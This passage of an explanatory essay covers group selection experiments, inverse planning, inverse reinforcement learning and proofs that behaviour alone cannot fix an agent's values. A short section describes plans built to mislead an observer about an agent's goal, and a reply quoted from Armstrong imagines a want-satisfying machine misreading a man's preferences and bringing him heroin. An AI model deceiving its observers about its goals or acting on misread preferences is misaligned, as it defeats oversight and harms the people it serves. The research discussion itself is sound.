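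Field observations also went against Wynne-Edwards, since predators do overrun their prey and their populations do crash. Animals sometimes lay fewer eggs than they could, but an animal may raise more young from four large eggs than from eight small ones. Yudkowsky, replying to a reader of *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, points out that the biologist George Williams found that apparent cases of restraint closely matched what was best for the individual. Even Goodnight (2005), a defender of group selection, counts Wynne-Edwards's explanation of population size among the "dismal failures" of this style of reasoning in *Multilevel selection*.

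### Wade's beetles

In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade created in the laboratory the conditions that seemed rare in nature. He started each population of flour beetles with 16 adults and counted the adults after 37 days. In one treatment he used the largest populations to start the next round, and in another he used the smallest. He started each new population with beetles from only one chosen population, so differences between populations could build up. In a control treatment he did not choose among populations, so only competition among individuals could change them.

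*The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* gives the averages for the two selected treatments after nine rounds. Wade's 1976 paper reports that the control populations shrank from more than 200 adults to about 50 over the same period.

| Populations Wade bred from | Average number of adults after nine rounds |
|---|---|
| The largest | 178 |
| No choice among populations | About 50 |
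| The smallest | 20 |

Yudkowsky makes his case with the smallest beetle populations, in which, he writes, the adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae". Someone who pictured nature as a careful manager might have expected the beetles to breed less and live in peace with plenty of food.

From his tests, Wade attributed the differences between treatments partly to cannibalism and partly to changes in how many eggs the beetles laid, how fast they developed and how much they weighed. His summary of these causes does not mention the sex of the victims, so that detail is uncertain. Wade studied cannibalism again in a 1980 experiment on how a population's structure affects its response to selection, and Goodnight lists this experiment among the studies that found a significant response.

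### What the biologists overlooked

Yudkowsky thinks the group selectionists went wrong before they did any mathematics. They started with an outcome they found beautiful, predators limiting their numbers to what their prey could support, and looked for a process that could produce it. When they found one, they didn't ask what else it might produce. Yudkowsky thinks someone who had asked neutrally how a population could stay small would have thought of eating other animals' young long before thinking of voluntary restraint.

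This is good advice wherever a forecaster knows what a process rewards. She should list all the ways of meeting the requirement, including the repellent ones, before she asks which is likely. The biologists might have passed the test, though. Yudkowsky calls Wade's result "massively obvious in retrospect", but nobody seems to have asked Wynne-Edwards's supporters to predict it. Flour beetles were well known to be cannibals, so anyone who knew the species had a good chance of getting it right.

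Wade's results also support group selection. Goodnight reports that every laboratory experiment he reviewed produced a significant response to it, usually larger than classical models would suggest. Yudkowsky leaves out Wade's more impressive treatment, which was breeding from the largest groups. The control populations, in which only individuals competed, shrank to about 50 beetles, so breeding from the smallest groups reinforced an existing decline. Breeding from the largest groups worked against that decline and kept the average at 178. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures* also reports signs that selection for large groups ran against selection within them. The large populations therefore came closest, in this experiment, to animals holding back for the good of the group.

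Wade also did not test Wynne-Edwards's idea in the small groups. Wynne-Edwards expected groups to survive because they avoided famine. Wade chose these groups for having few adults, and a group that ate its young met that standard just as well as one that laid fewer eggs.

Yudkowsky accepts that group selection is possible but doubts that its conditions occur often. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups*, a study of Japanese quail, lists these conditions as small groups, closely related members, little migration and the complete extinction of groups that fail. It notes that most biologists think this combination is too rare to matter much. The biologist David Sloan Wilson disagrees in Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, arguing that the laboratory groups form much as groups might in nature. Fieldwork is needed to find out how often the conditions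 occur, because laboratory results can show only that group selection works when they hold.

Wilson describes another experiment in which a common-sense forecast was wrong. William Muir, an animal breeder at Purdue University, wanted hens that laid more eggs. Breeding from the best layer in each cage, which seems the obvious method, reduced production because those hens had laid more by bullying their cage-mates. When Muir bred from all the hens in the most productive cages, production rose by 160 per cent in six generations.

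Wilson calls the bullies "psychopaths". The word is a useful summary of their behaviour, because it leads us to expect that such hens will do well individually but ruin the group when caged together. It would mislead anyone who inferred that the bullies differ from other hens in lacking remorse.

### Predicting a process that has no mind

Unlike every other case so far, natural selection has no beliefs, fears or values. As Yudkowsky writes, "the universe has no mind". It is still relevant to predicting other minds because people can use their own minds as a model for something that has none. The group selectionists did this when they simulated a manager who did not exist. Yudkowsky compares them to someone running a toy ecology like a model railway, who would be annoyed to see the foxes starve and would add something to stop them breeding.

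Human terms can still help here if they are defined by effects. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism and Group Selection*, biologists call a trait altruistic when it disadvantages the individual, even slightly. The definition doesn't require kindness, so a plant can be altruistic. Similarly, a biologist can adopt something like Dennett's intentional stance and ask what a gene would "want", as long as the only goal she attributes to it is leaving more copies. Wynne-Edwards in effect attributed a different goal, a stable population.

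Theory of this kind has predicted evolution successfully. It implies that selfish behaviour should become less common when animals don't move far, because its victims tend to be relatives or neighbours who share the same genes. Boots, Childs and colleagues tested this in *Experimental evidence that local interactions select against selfish behaviour* by controlling how far Indian meal moths could disperse. Cannibalism evolved as the theory predicted. They did not need to imagine being a moth or find cannibalism ugly.

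### Relatedness, acquaintance and records

Hebb thought human terms suited chimpanzees because chimpanzees are so like us. He observed that six months with chimpanzees tempts psychologists to use such terms more than a lifetime with dogs does. But he said he began to recognise human patterns in the chimpanzees only after several weeks, and that his conviction grew for months after that. Growing conviction is weak evidence of growing accuracy, as the overconfident couples in Eyal and colleagues' experiments showed.

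Familiarity with a species can matter more than relatedness in recognising its emotions. Molinaro and Wynne (2025) cite evidence that people recognise the emotions of dogs better than those of tree shrews, although tree shrews are more closely related to us. Children are worse than adults at recognising dogs' emotions, and people from cultures where few families keep dogs may also struggle.

Even people who know dogs can overlook the dog itself when judging how it feels. BBC Science Focus' *Think you understand your dog?* describes an experiment in which Holly Molinaro and Clive Wynne showed people films of a dog in pleasant and unpleasant situations. The viewers relied too much on whether someone was offering a treat or using a vacuum cleaner. Molinaro said that people "aren't even looking at the dog". S.M., the patient with amygdala damage, missed fear in faces for a similar reason.

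People sometimes judge a dog's mood to be the opposite of their own, rather than projecting their feelings onto it. In another experiment, the same researchers put people in a good or bad mood before showing them films of dogs against a black background. Setting the mood with pictures that had no animals in them had no effect on how people judged the dogs, according to ScienceAlert. But when the researchers used pictures chosen to match the species, people in a good mood thought the dogs looked sadder and people in a low mood thought they looked happier, according to BBC Science Focus' *Humans are absolutely terrible at reading dog emotions, study finds*. An observer who tried to correct for egocentric error by assuming that the dog felt less like her than it seemed to would have made this mistake worse.

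Hebb's remedy was to ask how an animal's present behaviour differs from its behaviour at other times, and whether the observer would have named the same emotion in a different situation. Someone who would call a dog's posture happy beside a treat and the same posture anxious beside a vacuum cleaner is judging by the object rather than by the dog's behaviour.

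## Inferring a goal from a path

The people who misjudged the dogs in Molinaro and Wynne's films looked at the treat or the vacuum cleaner and ignored the dog. Watching only the agent would be no better, because the same movement can suggest different goals in different surroundings. A man walking round a wall may want something behind it, but if he has just passed an open door that leads straight there, he probably wants something else. In inverse planning, the observer uses both kinds of evidence, estimating for each possible goal how likely an agent with that goal would be to act as this one did in this setting. John McCone reasoned this way informally when he looked for a purpose that would explain Cuba's air defences.

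In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) turned the idea into a mathematical model and compared it with people's judgements. They begin with a woman walking down a street who suddenly turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go. She may have finished an errand the observer did not notice, such as posting a letter, or she may be behaving erratically. All three explanations fit, so the observer has to consider both how well each accounts for her movements and how plausible it was to begin with.

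### A walker in a corridor

Bayes' rule does this weighing:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The left-hand side is the probability that the agent has a certain goal, given what it did. It is proportional to the probability that an agent with that goal would have acted this way times the prior, which is the goal's probability before anyone saw the agent move. The observer calculates the right-hand side for every goal on her list, then divides each result by the total so the probabilities add up to 1.

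To say how an agent with a given goal would act, she needs a decision model. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, use one that allows for mistakes:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(βQ)

Here exp(βQ) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power βQ. Q is the action's value for an agent with that goal, counting what the agent will have to do afterwards. β measures how reliably the agent picks better actions. When β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, it takes the best action more often.

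Suppose a walker in a long corridor wants to reach either the left or the right end, and the observer considers the two equally likely. Each step costs him 1. If he wants the right end and is ten steps away from it, a step to the right puts him on course for a total cost of 10, so its *Q* is −10. A step to the left has a *Q* of −12, because he must also undo it. The wrong step is worse by 2 wherever he stands, so the chance that he steps towards his goal is

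1 / (1 + exp(−2β))

With β = 1 this is 0.88. A walker who wants the right end would take three steps to the right with probability 0.88³, or about 0.68. One who wants the left end would do so with probability 0.12³, or about 0.002. Since the goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability that he wants the right end after taking those three steps is about 0.998.

A less reliable walker gives weaker evidence of its goal. With β = 0.25, the chance of a step towards the goal is 0.62, and the same three steps raise the probability that the goal is at the right end to about 0.82.

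| Steps seen | Probability of right end, β = 1 | Probability of right end, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| One right | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Two right | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Three right | 0.998 | 0.82 |
| Three right, then one left | 0.98 | 0.73 |

The prior matters most when the evidence is weak. If the observer knows that nine in ten walkers go to the left end, and she sees one take three steps to the right, she should be 98 per cent sure that this walker is heading for the right end when β is 1, but only 33 per cent sure when β is 0.25.

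She can also use the result to predict his next step, by averaging over the goals he might have. Knowing someone's goal doesn't help much with this if he pursues it carelessly. After three steps to the right, the reliable walker will step right again with probability 0.88. The unreliable one will do so with probability 0.58, although she is 82 per cent sure that he wants the right end.

This calculation assumes that the walker will go straight to his goal after the step in question. In Baker and colleagues' model, he continues to make occasional mistakes, so a wrong step adds somewhat more to the expected length of his route.

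### Aliens in mazes

To find out whether people reason like this, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving through a maze. They told the participants that each dot was a member of an intelligent alien species that scientists had filmed, and that it was moving towards a goal. The maze was a grid 17 squares wide and nine high, with three possible goals marked A, B and C. A wall rose from the bottom edge, and in some mazes it had a gap that the alien could go through. Each of the 99 animations stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

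The gap affected people's judgements much as inverse planning implies. When an alien went around a solid wall, people thought A and B were about equally likely to be its goal, since the shortest paths to both went that way. When the alien went around a wall that had a gap, they thought B was less likely, because an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. If it then turned towards B, they quickly switched to B.

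The researchers compared these ratings with four models. One assumed that the alien had a single fixed goal. Another allowed the goal to change, and a third allowed for a subgoal, a place the alien wanted to pass through first. The fourth was a rule of thumb that ignored the earlier path and took the goal to be whatever the alien had most recently moved towards.

In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of each path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched an alien complete up to four journeys and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and people's answers, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

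| Model | Goal partway along a path | Goal at an earlier point | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment because most paths pointed clearly to one goal. The difference came from a few cases where the alien had gone around a wall instead of through its gap, and its latest steps fitted A and B equally well. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B because of the earlier detour, while the rule of thumb gave them about the same probability. These cases are better evidence for inverse planning than the high correlations are.

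The third experiment separated the models more clearly. If an alien took a large detour through the same spot from several starting points, people expected it to pass through that spot again. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route. The changing-goal model treated each detour as a change of goal, so it predicted further arbitrary changes.

An observer who allows subgoals has to avoid inventing too many of them, since a long enough list will fit any path exactly. A Bayesian observer does this by giving complicated goals a lower prior probability. If a man strays a few yards on his way home from work, the detour probably has no purpose. But if he goes several blocks out of his way to the same corner every evening, even on days when he starts from the doctor's surgery, he probably wants something there.

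The estimate of β also depends on which goals the observer considers possible. In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model fitted best with β at 0.5, because under that model detours could only be mistakes. The changing-goal model fitted best with β at 2, because some of the same detours could be the result of a change of goal. An observer who hasn't considered an agent's real goal may therefore conclude that the agent is careless.

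These experiments test how people infer goals, not how accurately they do it. The researchers drew the aliens' paths, so the aliens had no goals of their own. In their models, the researchers also assumed that aliens dislike walking further than necessary and can see the whole maze. They think people make similar assumptions but did not test this. People have plenty of practice at getting around obstacles, so they probably have a good model of how others decide where to walk. Their model of how others decide can be poor in other situations, as it was when Milgram's students predicted how many volunteers would obey an order to give electric shocks.

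The results also don't settle whether people infer goals by theory or by simulation. Saxe had argued against simulation theory four years earlier, but she and her colleagues accept that their model fits either view. An observer could work backwards from a path using a theory of how agents plan, or she could use her own planning and ask which goal would have made her take that path. They suggest measuring how each observer plans her own route through a maze and checking whether this predicts how she interprets other agents in it.

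### From goals to reward functions

A walker's goal is a single place, but most agents care about many things to different degrees. To predict what they will do when circumstances change, an observer needs to know how they trade one thing against another, which a reward function specifies. In reinforcement learning, programmers supply the reward function and a program learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover an agent's whole reward function from its behaviour.

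In 1998 the computer scientist Stuart Russell set out the inverse problem of working out which reward function an agent is maximising. The observer has a record of what the agent did in various circumstances, a record of what it could sense, and a model of its environment. In 2000 Russell and Andrew Ng published three methods for solving this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Two of them require the agent's complete policy, which is what it would do in every possible situation. The third needs only a limited set of observed paths, which is closer to what a real observer has.

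All three methods assume that the agent behaves optimally, and even then many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, if every outcome has a reward of zero, any behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell therefore chose the reward function that made the observed behaviour outperform the alternatives by the most, but an agent's real reward function need not have that property. Later proofs showed that even less can be inferred from behaviour than this ambiguity suggests.

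Ramachandran and Amir argued in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) that an observer usually has too little information to settle on one reward function. They describe an agent that keeps returning to a place from which it may move, by chance, to either of two others. The agent may value the place itself or one of the places it sometimes reaches from there. Similarly, someone who keeps going back to a fruit machine may enjoy playing or may want the jackpot.

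Their method uses Bayes' rule, as in the corridor, to assign a probability to every reward function. The likelihood again has the form exp(βQ), though they write α instead of β, so the method now allows for an agent that makes mistakes. The prior can express what the observer already knows, for instance that a few outcomes matter a great deal and the rest very little. They also proved that Ng and Russell's method is equivalent to theirs with one particular prior, if the agent behaves optimally and the observer knows its complete policy.

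Ramachandran and Amir compared the two methods on randomly generated problems with between 10 and 1,000 possible situations. They used simulated agents with known reward functions, so unlike Baker's team, they could check the inferred rewards. One kind of agent had stopped learning before its behaviour was optimal, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. For both kinds, the Bayesian method recovered the rewards substantially more accurately than the older method.

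Some methods for inferring an agent's goal make reward depend only on the situation the agent is in, partly because observers seldom know much about how the agent values the actions themselves. Ginges and colleagues questioned settlers who were angered by an offer of money for land. For such a method to represent that anger, its description of the situation would have to include the offer.

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) looked for a probability distribution over whole routes that matched people's average observed behaviour, such as how far they drove on fast roads. Many distributions do this, so they chose the one with the highest entropy, which adds the fewest assumptions beyond the match. When each action has only one possible outcome, the probability of a route is then proportional to exp(total reward), so a route whose total reward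 is lower by 1 is about 2.7 times less likely.

If three routes are equally good and two of them begin with the same turn, the maximum-entropy method gives each route a probability of one third. A rule that assigns probabilities turn by turn, as in the corridor, gives one half to the route with its own first turn and one quarter to each of the others. The first result seems more sensible if drivers choose between whole routes, and the second if they decide at each junction.

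*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008) applied this approach to more than 100,000 miles of driving by over 25 taxi drivers. It used the drivers' inferred preferences to predict the next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination of a partly completed journey. The last is the corridor problem on a city's road network. A later version, maximum causal entropy, deals with agents that cannot know in advance how chance events will turn out. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) described it as the most popular formulation at the time.

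### Agents that forget

In the decision models described so far, the agent knows its surroundings and any mistakes are random. People often make systematic mistakes because they act sensibly on false beliefs. Maxi, the puppet in Wimmer and Perner's experiment, looks for his chocolate where he left it because he doesn't know that his mother has moved it. An observer who assumed that Maxi knew where the chocolate was would see him go elsewhere and conclude that he did not want it.

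In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) model agents whose beliefs are wrong because their memory is faulty. Their example is someone who looks for a lost phone in several unlikely places. The search looks irrational to anyone who knows where the phone is, but it may be a good plan for someone who has forgotten when they last used it.

The researchers tested the model on simulated agents in a T-shaped maze. A room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball, and the two arms at the top end in different objects. The agent earns a reward for reaching the arm with the matching object, and the reward is larger if it gets there sooner. At every step, each of its memories of seeing the object has a fixed chance, called the memory decay rate, of being erased.

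They trained a separate agent for each decay rate, so that each learned the best way to act with the memory it had:

| Memory decay rate | What the agent learned to do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Look at the object once, then go straight to the matching arm |
| 0.4 | Look several times before leaving |
| 0.7 | Go back to check again after forgetting |
| 1 | Skip the room and pick an arm at random |

Looking several times makes sense for the agent with a decay rate of 0.4. It has only a 22 per cent chance of remembering a single sighting three steps later. If it looks on four steps in a row, it has a 40 per cent chance of remembering at least one sighting three steps after the last look. An observer who assumed the agent had a perfect memory would think it was dawdling, and might infer that it liked being in the room.

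Zhu and colleagues then reversed the model to infer an agent's decay rate from its movements. For each possible rate, their program simulates many versions of what the agent might still remember. It works out what an agent with each set of memories would probably do, and gives more weight to the rates and memories that predicted the action the agent took. The program estimates both how forgetful the agent is and what it currently believes.

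After 100 steps, the average error in the estimated decay rate was 0.0087, on a scale from 0 to 1. The error had fallen by 90 per cent by step 45. In one run with a true rate of 0.4, the program took a while to distinguish 0.4 from 0.6, because agents with those rates often behave alike. When the researchers made the agents' choices much more random, the estimates improved more slowly and ended up less accurate.

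They also built an assistant that could do nothing, remind the agent of what it had seen, or tell it where to go, which carried a larger penalty. The assistant learned to leave agents with good memories alone and to remind moderately forgetful ones. It more often directed agents with decay rates of 0.9 or more, which would probably have forgotten a reminder immediately.

The small errors are less impressive because the researchers made the problem easy. They gave the program a correct model of the maze, of what the agents wanted and of how their memories failed. It had only to choose a number for how forgetful each agent was, from 11 candidates that always included the true value. The experiment shows that behaviour can reveal how forgetful an agent is when everything else about it is known. No people took part, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their simple memory model is probably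 insufficient for realistic agents.

Other researchers have modelled agents that misunderstand how their environment works or have limited time to plan. Such models could help explain the behaviour of the woman on the railway platform who always does what she did last time. But somebody has to think of habit as a possible explanation before the calculation can give it weight.

### What the observer has to supply

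None of these methods requires the observer to share the agent's feelings. The people who watched the mazes knew nothing about what the aliens felt, and a computer could make the same inferences without feeling anything. Inverse planning therefore avoids the limit Yudkowsky identified, that people cannot use their own brains to simulate an emotion they have never had. An observer who has never been afraid of the dark can still work out that someone will go to some trouble to avoid it, by watching which routes he takes home at night and how much longer they are than the direct one.

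She does need a list of goals he might have, and she can't infer a goal that is missing from it. If the walker in the corridor only wants a drink from a machine halfway to the right end, the observer who considered just the two ends will be 99.8 per cent sure of the wrong goal. Adding one more possibility can change her conclusion considerably. Suppose she also considers that he may be wandering at random, and thinks all three possibilities equally likely beforehand. With β at 1, after three steps to the right, the probability that he wants the right end is only 84 per cent, and the probability that he is wandering is 15 per cent.

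Early programs for recognising goals needed even more information. They matched an agent's actions against a library of known plans, according to *Planning as Goal Recognition* (Rosa, Honorio and colleagues, 2026). In 2009 Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner replaced the library with a planning program that works out how an agent would pursue each goal. This lets an observer recognise a plan she has never seen before, provided she has thought of the goal.

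She also needs the right decision model, which is especially hard to choose when the agent knows that someone is watching. A cooperative agent may make its goal more obvious. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) describe how a robot can choose a plan that helps a human colleague recognise its goal early. Such plans are usually less efficient than the best direct one. Other researchers they cite have designed plans that mislead an observer.

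In the corridor, a walker who wants the left end can deceive the observer by first taking three steps to the right. This adds six steps to his walk, three out and three back. Suppose the observer thinks beforehand that one walker in a hundred would do this, and that the rest are honest and equally likely to want either end. With β at 1, she should then be 97 per cent sure of the right end after three steps, rather than the 99.8 per cent she would be if she took every walker to be honest. Most of the remaining 3 per cent is the chance that he is deceiving her. More steps to the right would soon rule out an honest walker who wants the left end, but not a deceiver who is willing to walk further.

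## Why behaviour alone does not reveal an agent's values

The observer who saw a man take three steps to the right in a corridor concluded that he almost certainly wanted to reach the right end. She assumed that β, the measure of how reliably he picks better actions, was positive, but the formula also allows a negative β. If β is −1, he steps away from the end he wants with probability 0.88, and the same three steps make it 99.8 per cent likely that he wants the left end.

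Nobody expects to meet a man who tends to walk away from the end he wants, but watching him in the corridor cannot rule this out. Suppose the observer starts by thinking that he is equally likely to want either end, and equally likely to be competent (β = 1) or self-defeating (β = −1). A competent walker who wants the right end and a self-defeating one who wants the left end each take three steps to the right with probability 0.68, so after seeing those steps she should still think the two ends equally likely. More steps would not help, because the two walkers are equally likely to step right from anywhere between the ends.

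### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this difficulty is general. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, their term for a decision model. A planner takes in any reward function and produces a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner *p* and a reward function *R* fit the agent when *p*(*R*) is the policy the agent follows.

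Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that an observer already knows an agent's whole policy and can predict everything it does, so limited evidence is not a problem. She still cannot work out its reward function, because its behaviour is compatible with any values if she makes no assumptions about how it decides. Whatever reward function she proposes, some planner turns it into the agent's policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces that policy.

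Ng and Russell faced the problem that different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. An observer can remove most of this ambiguity by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments. But however many environments she watches, she is still left with ambiguity about the agent's planner, which is how it turns a reward function into behaviour.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

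Scientists constantly face data that many theories fit, and they usually prefer the simplest one, a policy known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. They then describe three pairs that fit any agent and that nobody would accept as an account of a person:

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies |
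|---|---|---|
| Always produces the agent's actual policy | 0 for everything | The agent wants nothing |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else | The agent wants to do exactly what it does and never makes a mistake |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else | The agent wants to do anything else and always fails |

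The proof that these pairs are simple starts from the simplest pair that fits the agent. Suppose the shortest program for that pair is a million bits long. One short extra instruction applies the pair's planner to its reward function, which gives the agent's policy. Another short instruction, different for each pair in the table, turns the policy into that pair. For the second pair, it would be "reward whatever the policy does, and pick the action with the highest reward". If these instructions take a few hundred bits, none of the three pairs needs a program much longer than a million bits, so all three are almost as simple as the simplest pair.

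A similar argument applies to a person's values and their exact opposite. If a planner and a reward function together describe someone sensibly, we can reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse the signs again before it plans. The new program produces the same behaviour and is hardly longer.

A sensible pair might still be simpler than those in the table. Even a small advantage would matter, because a typical simplicity prior halves a theory's probability for each extra bit. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible pair is much more complex, but they present this as a conjecture. Such a pair has to specify where a person goes wrong and by how much. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine. No one could tell from the prices alone how much of each was a mistake.

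People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices were rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A sensible pair therefore contains information about whoever is judging the agent, as well as about the agent. This makes the conjecture plausible, though complexity also depends on the programming language used to measure it. Somebody could design a language that expresses the sensible pair in a single character. The proof excludes such languages by requiring that the simple instructions it uses be short.

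### When the ambiguity affects predictions

The observer can still predict the agent, since she already knows its policy. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong compares the observer to a physicist offered a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. The physicist can use either theory, because both make the same predictions.

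An agent's preferences matter in practice when someone intends to act on them. A reader's reply to Armstrong considers a machine built to give people what they want. A man drinks coffee every day and has never tried heroin. The machine could conclude that he would rather not drink coffee and drinks it only out of weakness, in which case it would help him give it up. It could also conclude that he wants heroin, since he would be happy if he took it, and that avoiding it is his mistake, in which case it would bring him some. Both conclusions fit everything he does, given suitable assumptions about how he turns his wants into actions.

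A parole board or an intelligence analyst who only needs a forecast can ignore the difference between pairs that predict the same behaviour in every situation. But observers see an agent in only some situations, and pairs that fit what they saw may predict different behaviour in a new one.

Suppose a builder opens a dead-end side passage halfway along the corridor. For a walker who wants the left end, going into the passage is exactly as bad as stepping right, since he would have to undo either step. If he tends to choose bad steps, he is equally likely to take either. The two walkers now behave differently:

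| Next step at the passage | Competent, wants the right end | Self-defeating, wants the left end |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 79% | 47% |
| Into the passage | 11% | 47% |
| Left | 11% | 6% |

If an observer thought the two equally likely and then saw the man enter the passage, the observer should be 81 per cent sure that he was the self-defeating one.

However, this test would not detect another self-defeating walker. He wants above all to avoid the right end, but his planning reverses all his wishes before he acts on them, so he behaves like the competent walker in every building. The observer can assume that he wants the right end and still predict his behaviour just as accurately.

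Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, similarly changed the surroundings of a language model moving through a grid. When a locked door blocked the way to its target, the model picked up the key in every run. It may have done so only to reach the target, or the key may also have attracted it for some other reason. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The model therefore used the key mainly as a means of reaching the target, but the runs with the door could not have revealed that the key also attracted it.

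### Telling beliefs from desires

Even when an agent decides well, its behaviour may not show whether it acts because of what it believes or because of what it wants. In the Cuban example, one imaginary Soviet leader sent the missiles because he expected the Americans to give way, and another sent them because he valued success far more. An analyst watching the ships could not have told the two leaders apart. A convincing American threat would have shown the difference, because it would have stopped the first leader but not the second, who already expected a response.

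Behaviour alone does not reveal an agent's values because an expected value multiplies probabilities by values, so a higher probability can have the same effect as a higher value. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, notes that an observer cannot recover both an agent's goal and its model of the world from behaviour without further assumptions. An observer who already knows the goal, though, can often recover the model.

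Suppose a doctor chooses between two drugs. The first works only on patients with one gene variant, the second only on patients with another, and nobody can tell which variant a patient has. An experimenter varies the share of patients with the first variant and tells the doctor what it is. The doctor wants to cure as many people as possible, and switches to the first drug when the share passes 60 per cent. At that point he must expect each drug to cure the same number of people, so he must think the second drug's cure rate among patients with the second variant is 1.5 times the first drug's rate among patients with the first (0.6 × 1 = 0.4 × 1.5).

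The experimenter can draw this conclusion only because she knows what the doctor wants. A doctor who thought the drugs equally effective but cared one and a half times as much about patients with the second variant would switch at the same point.

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt formalised this method as a theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). They consider an agent with a known utility function that responds optimally to every change of this kind in its surroundings. Except in rare cases such as exact ties, its choices reveal the causal relations among all the factors that affect its utility. According to Levine, an agent that responds slightly less than optimally reveals a slightly inaccurate model of these causal relations. The theorem assumes that the agent's decisions do not change those factors.

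Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, remove that restriction by studying agents that can pursue goals made up of several sub-goals. The observer offers the agent a choice between two such goals and notes which one it pursues, which shows which it is more likely to achieve. From many such choices she can estimate the probability *P* that an action leads to a particular result. Her error is at most

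√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

where *n* is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle. δ measures how far it may fall short of the best possible agent, from 0 if it does equally well to 1 if it may always fail. If the true probability is 0.5 and the agent does as well as possible, goals with 51 sub-goals fix her estimate to within 0.1, and goals with 201 fix it to within 0.05. An agent that succeeds only half as often as the best one needs 101 sub-goals to fix it to within 0.1. If the agent can achieve only immediate results, its choices reveal nothing about these probabilities.

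These theorems require an observer who knows what the agent is trying to do and can put it through a large set of tests, but an analyst could not know what Khrushchev was trying to do or test him in this way.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show how much can remain uncertain when the observer knows the goal but has seen only one environment. In their example, an AI system chooses treatments to keep as many patients healthy as possible, and has learned exactly how well each treatment works on its current patients. There are five equally common kinds of patient, and two of them have healthy blood pressure. A hospital then wants to use the system for patients who all take a second drug that gives them healthy blood pressure. Nobody has seen how the other three kinds of patient would respond to the treatments in that condition. The table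 shows the share of patients who would be healthy according to two models of the world, both of which fit everything the observer has seen:

| | Current patients, both models | With the second drug, first model | With the second drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

The system now chooses treatment B. It will still choose B for the new patients if it has learned the first model, but will switch to A if it has learned the second. An observer who has seen only its past choices and their results cannot tell which it will do.

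Bellot and colleagues also prove when she can rule out a choice. This is easier if the new condition was already common among the old patients, because the models can then differ for only a few people. Watching the system in several environments also helps. But if she knows only that something about blood pressure will change, and the system has no more information than that, she cannot rule out any choice.

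### How much a wrong decision model matters

Outside such theorems, an observer has to assume a decision model, and it will always be wrong to some degree. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors she can tolerate if she has unlimited data. If she assumes that the agent always acts optimally, she can tolerate none. She can tolerate some if she uses the model from the corridor, in which better actions are exponentially more likely. With that model, she can use the wrong β and still rank all the agent's possible policies as the agent would. Even if the agent's mistakes follow a different pattern, she will still correctly identify the policies it would consider best, as long as it takes its best actions most often. Neither guarantee covers the self-defeating walker, because the first requires a positive β and he takes his best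 actions least often.

She also has to know how the agent discounts the future, meaning how much less it values a reward it has to wait for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that even a tiny error about the discounting can produce a very large error in the inferred reward function.

Suppose an observer thinks the agent values a reward one step away at 90 per cent of the same reward now. Imagine a room that lends the agent 9 points when it enters and takes back 10 when it leaves one step later. If she is right, this loan is worth nothing to the agent (9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0) and does not affect its behaviour, so she cannot tell from that behaviour whether the agent's reward function contains such loans, or how large they are. But if the true figure is 91 per cent, the loan is worth −0.1 points to the agent, and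 one a thousand times larger is worth −100. The reward function she infers could contain a loan that large, and would then wrongly imply that an agent with the true figure strongly dislikes a room it does not mind at all.

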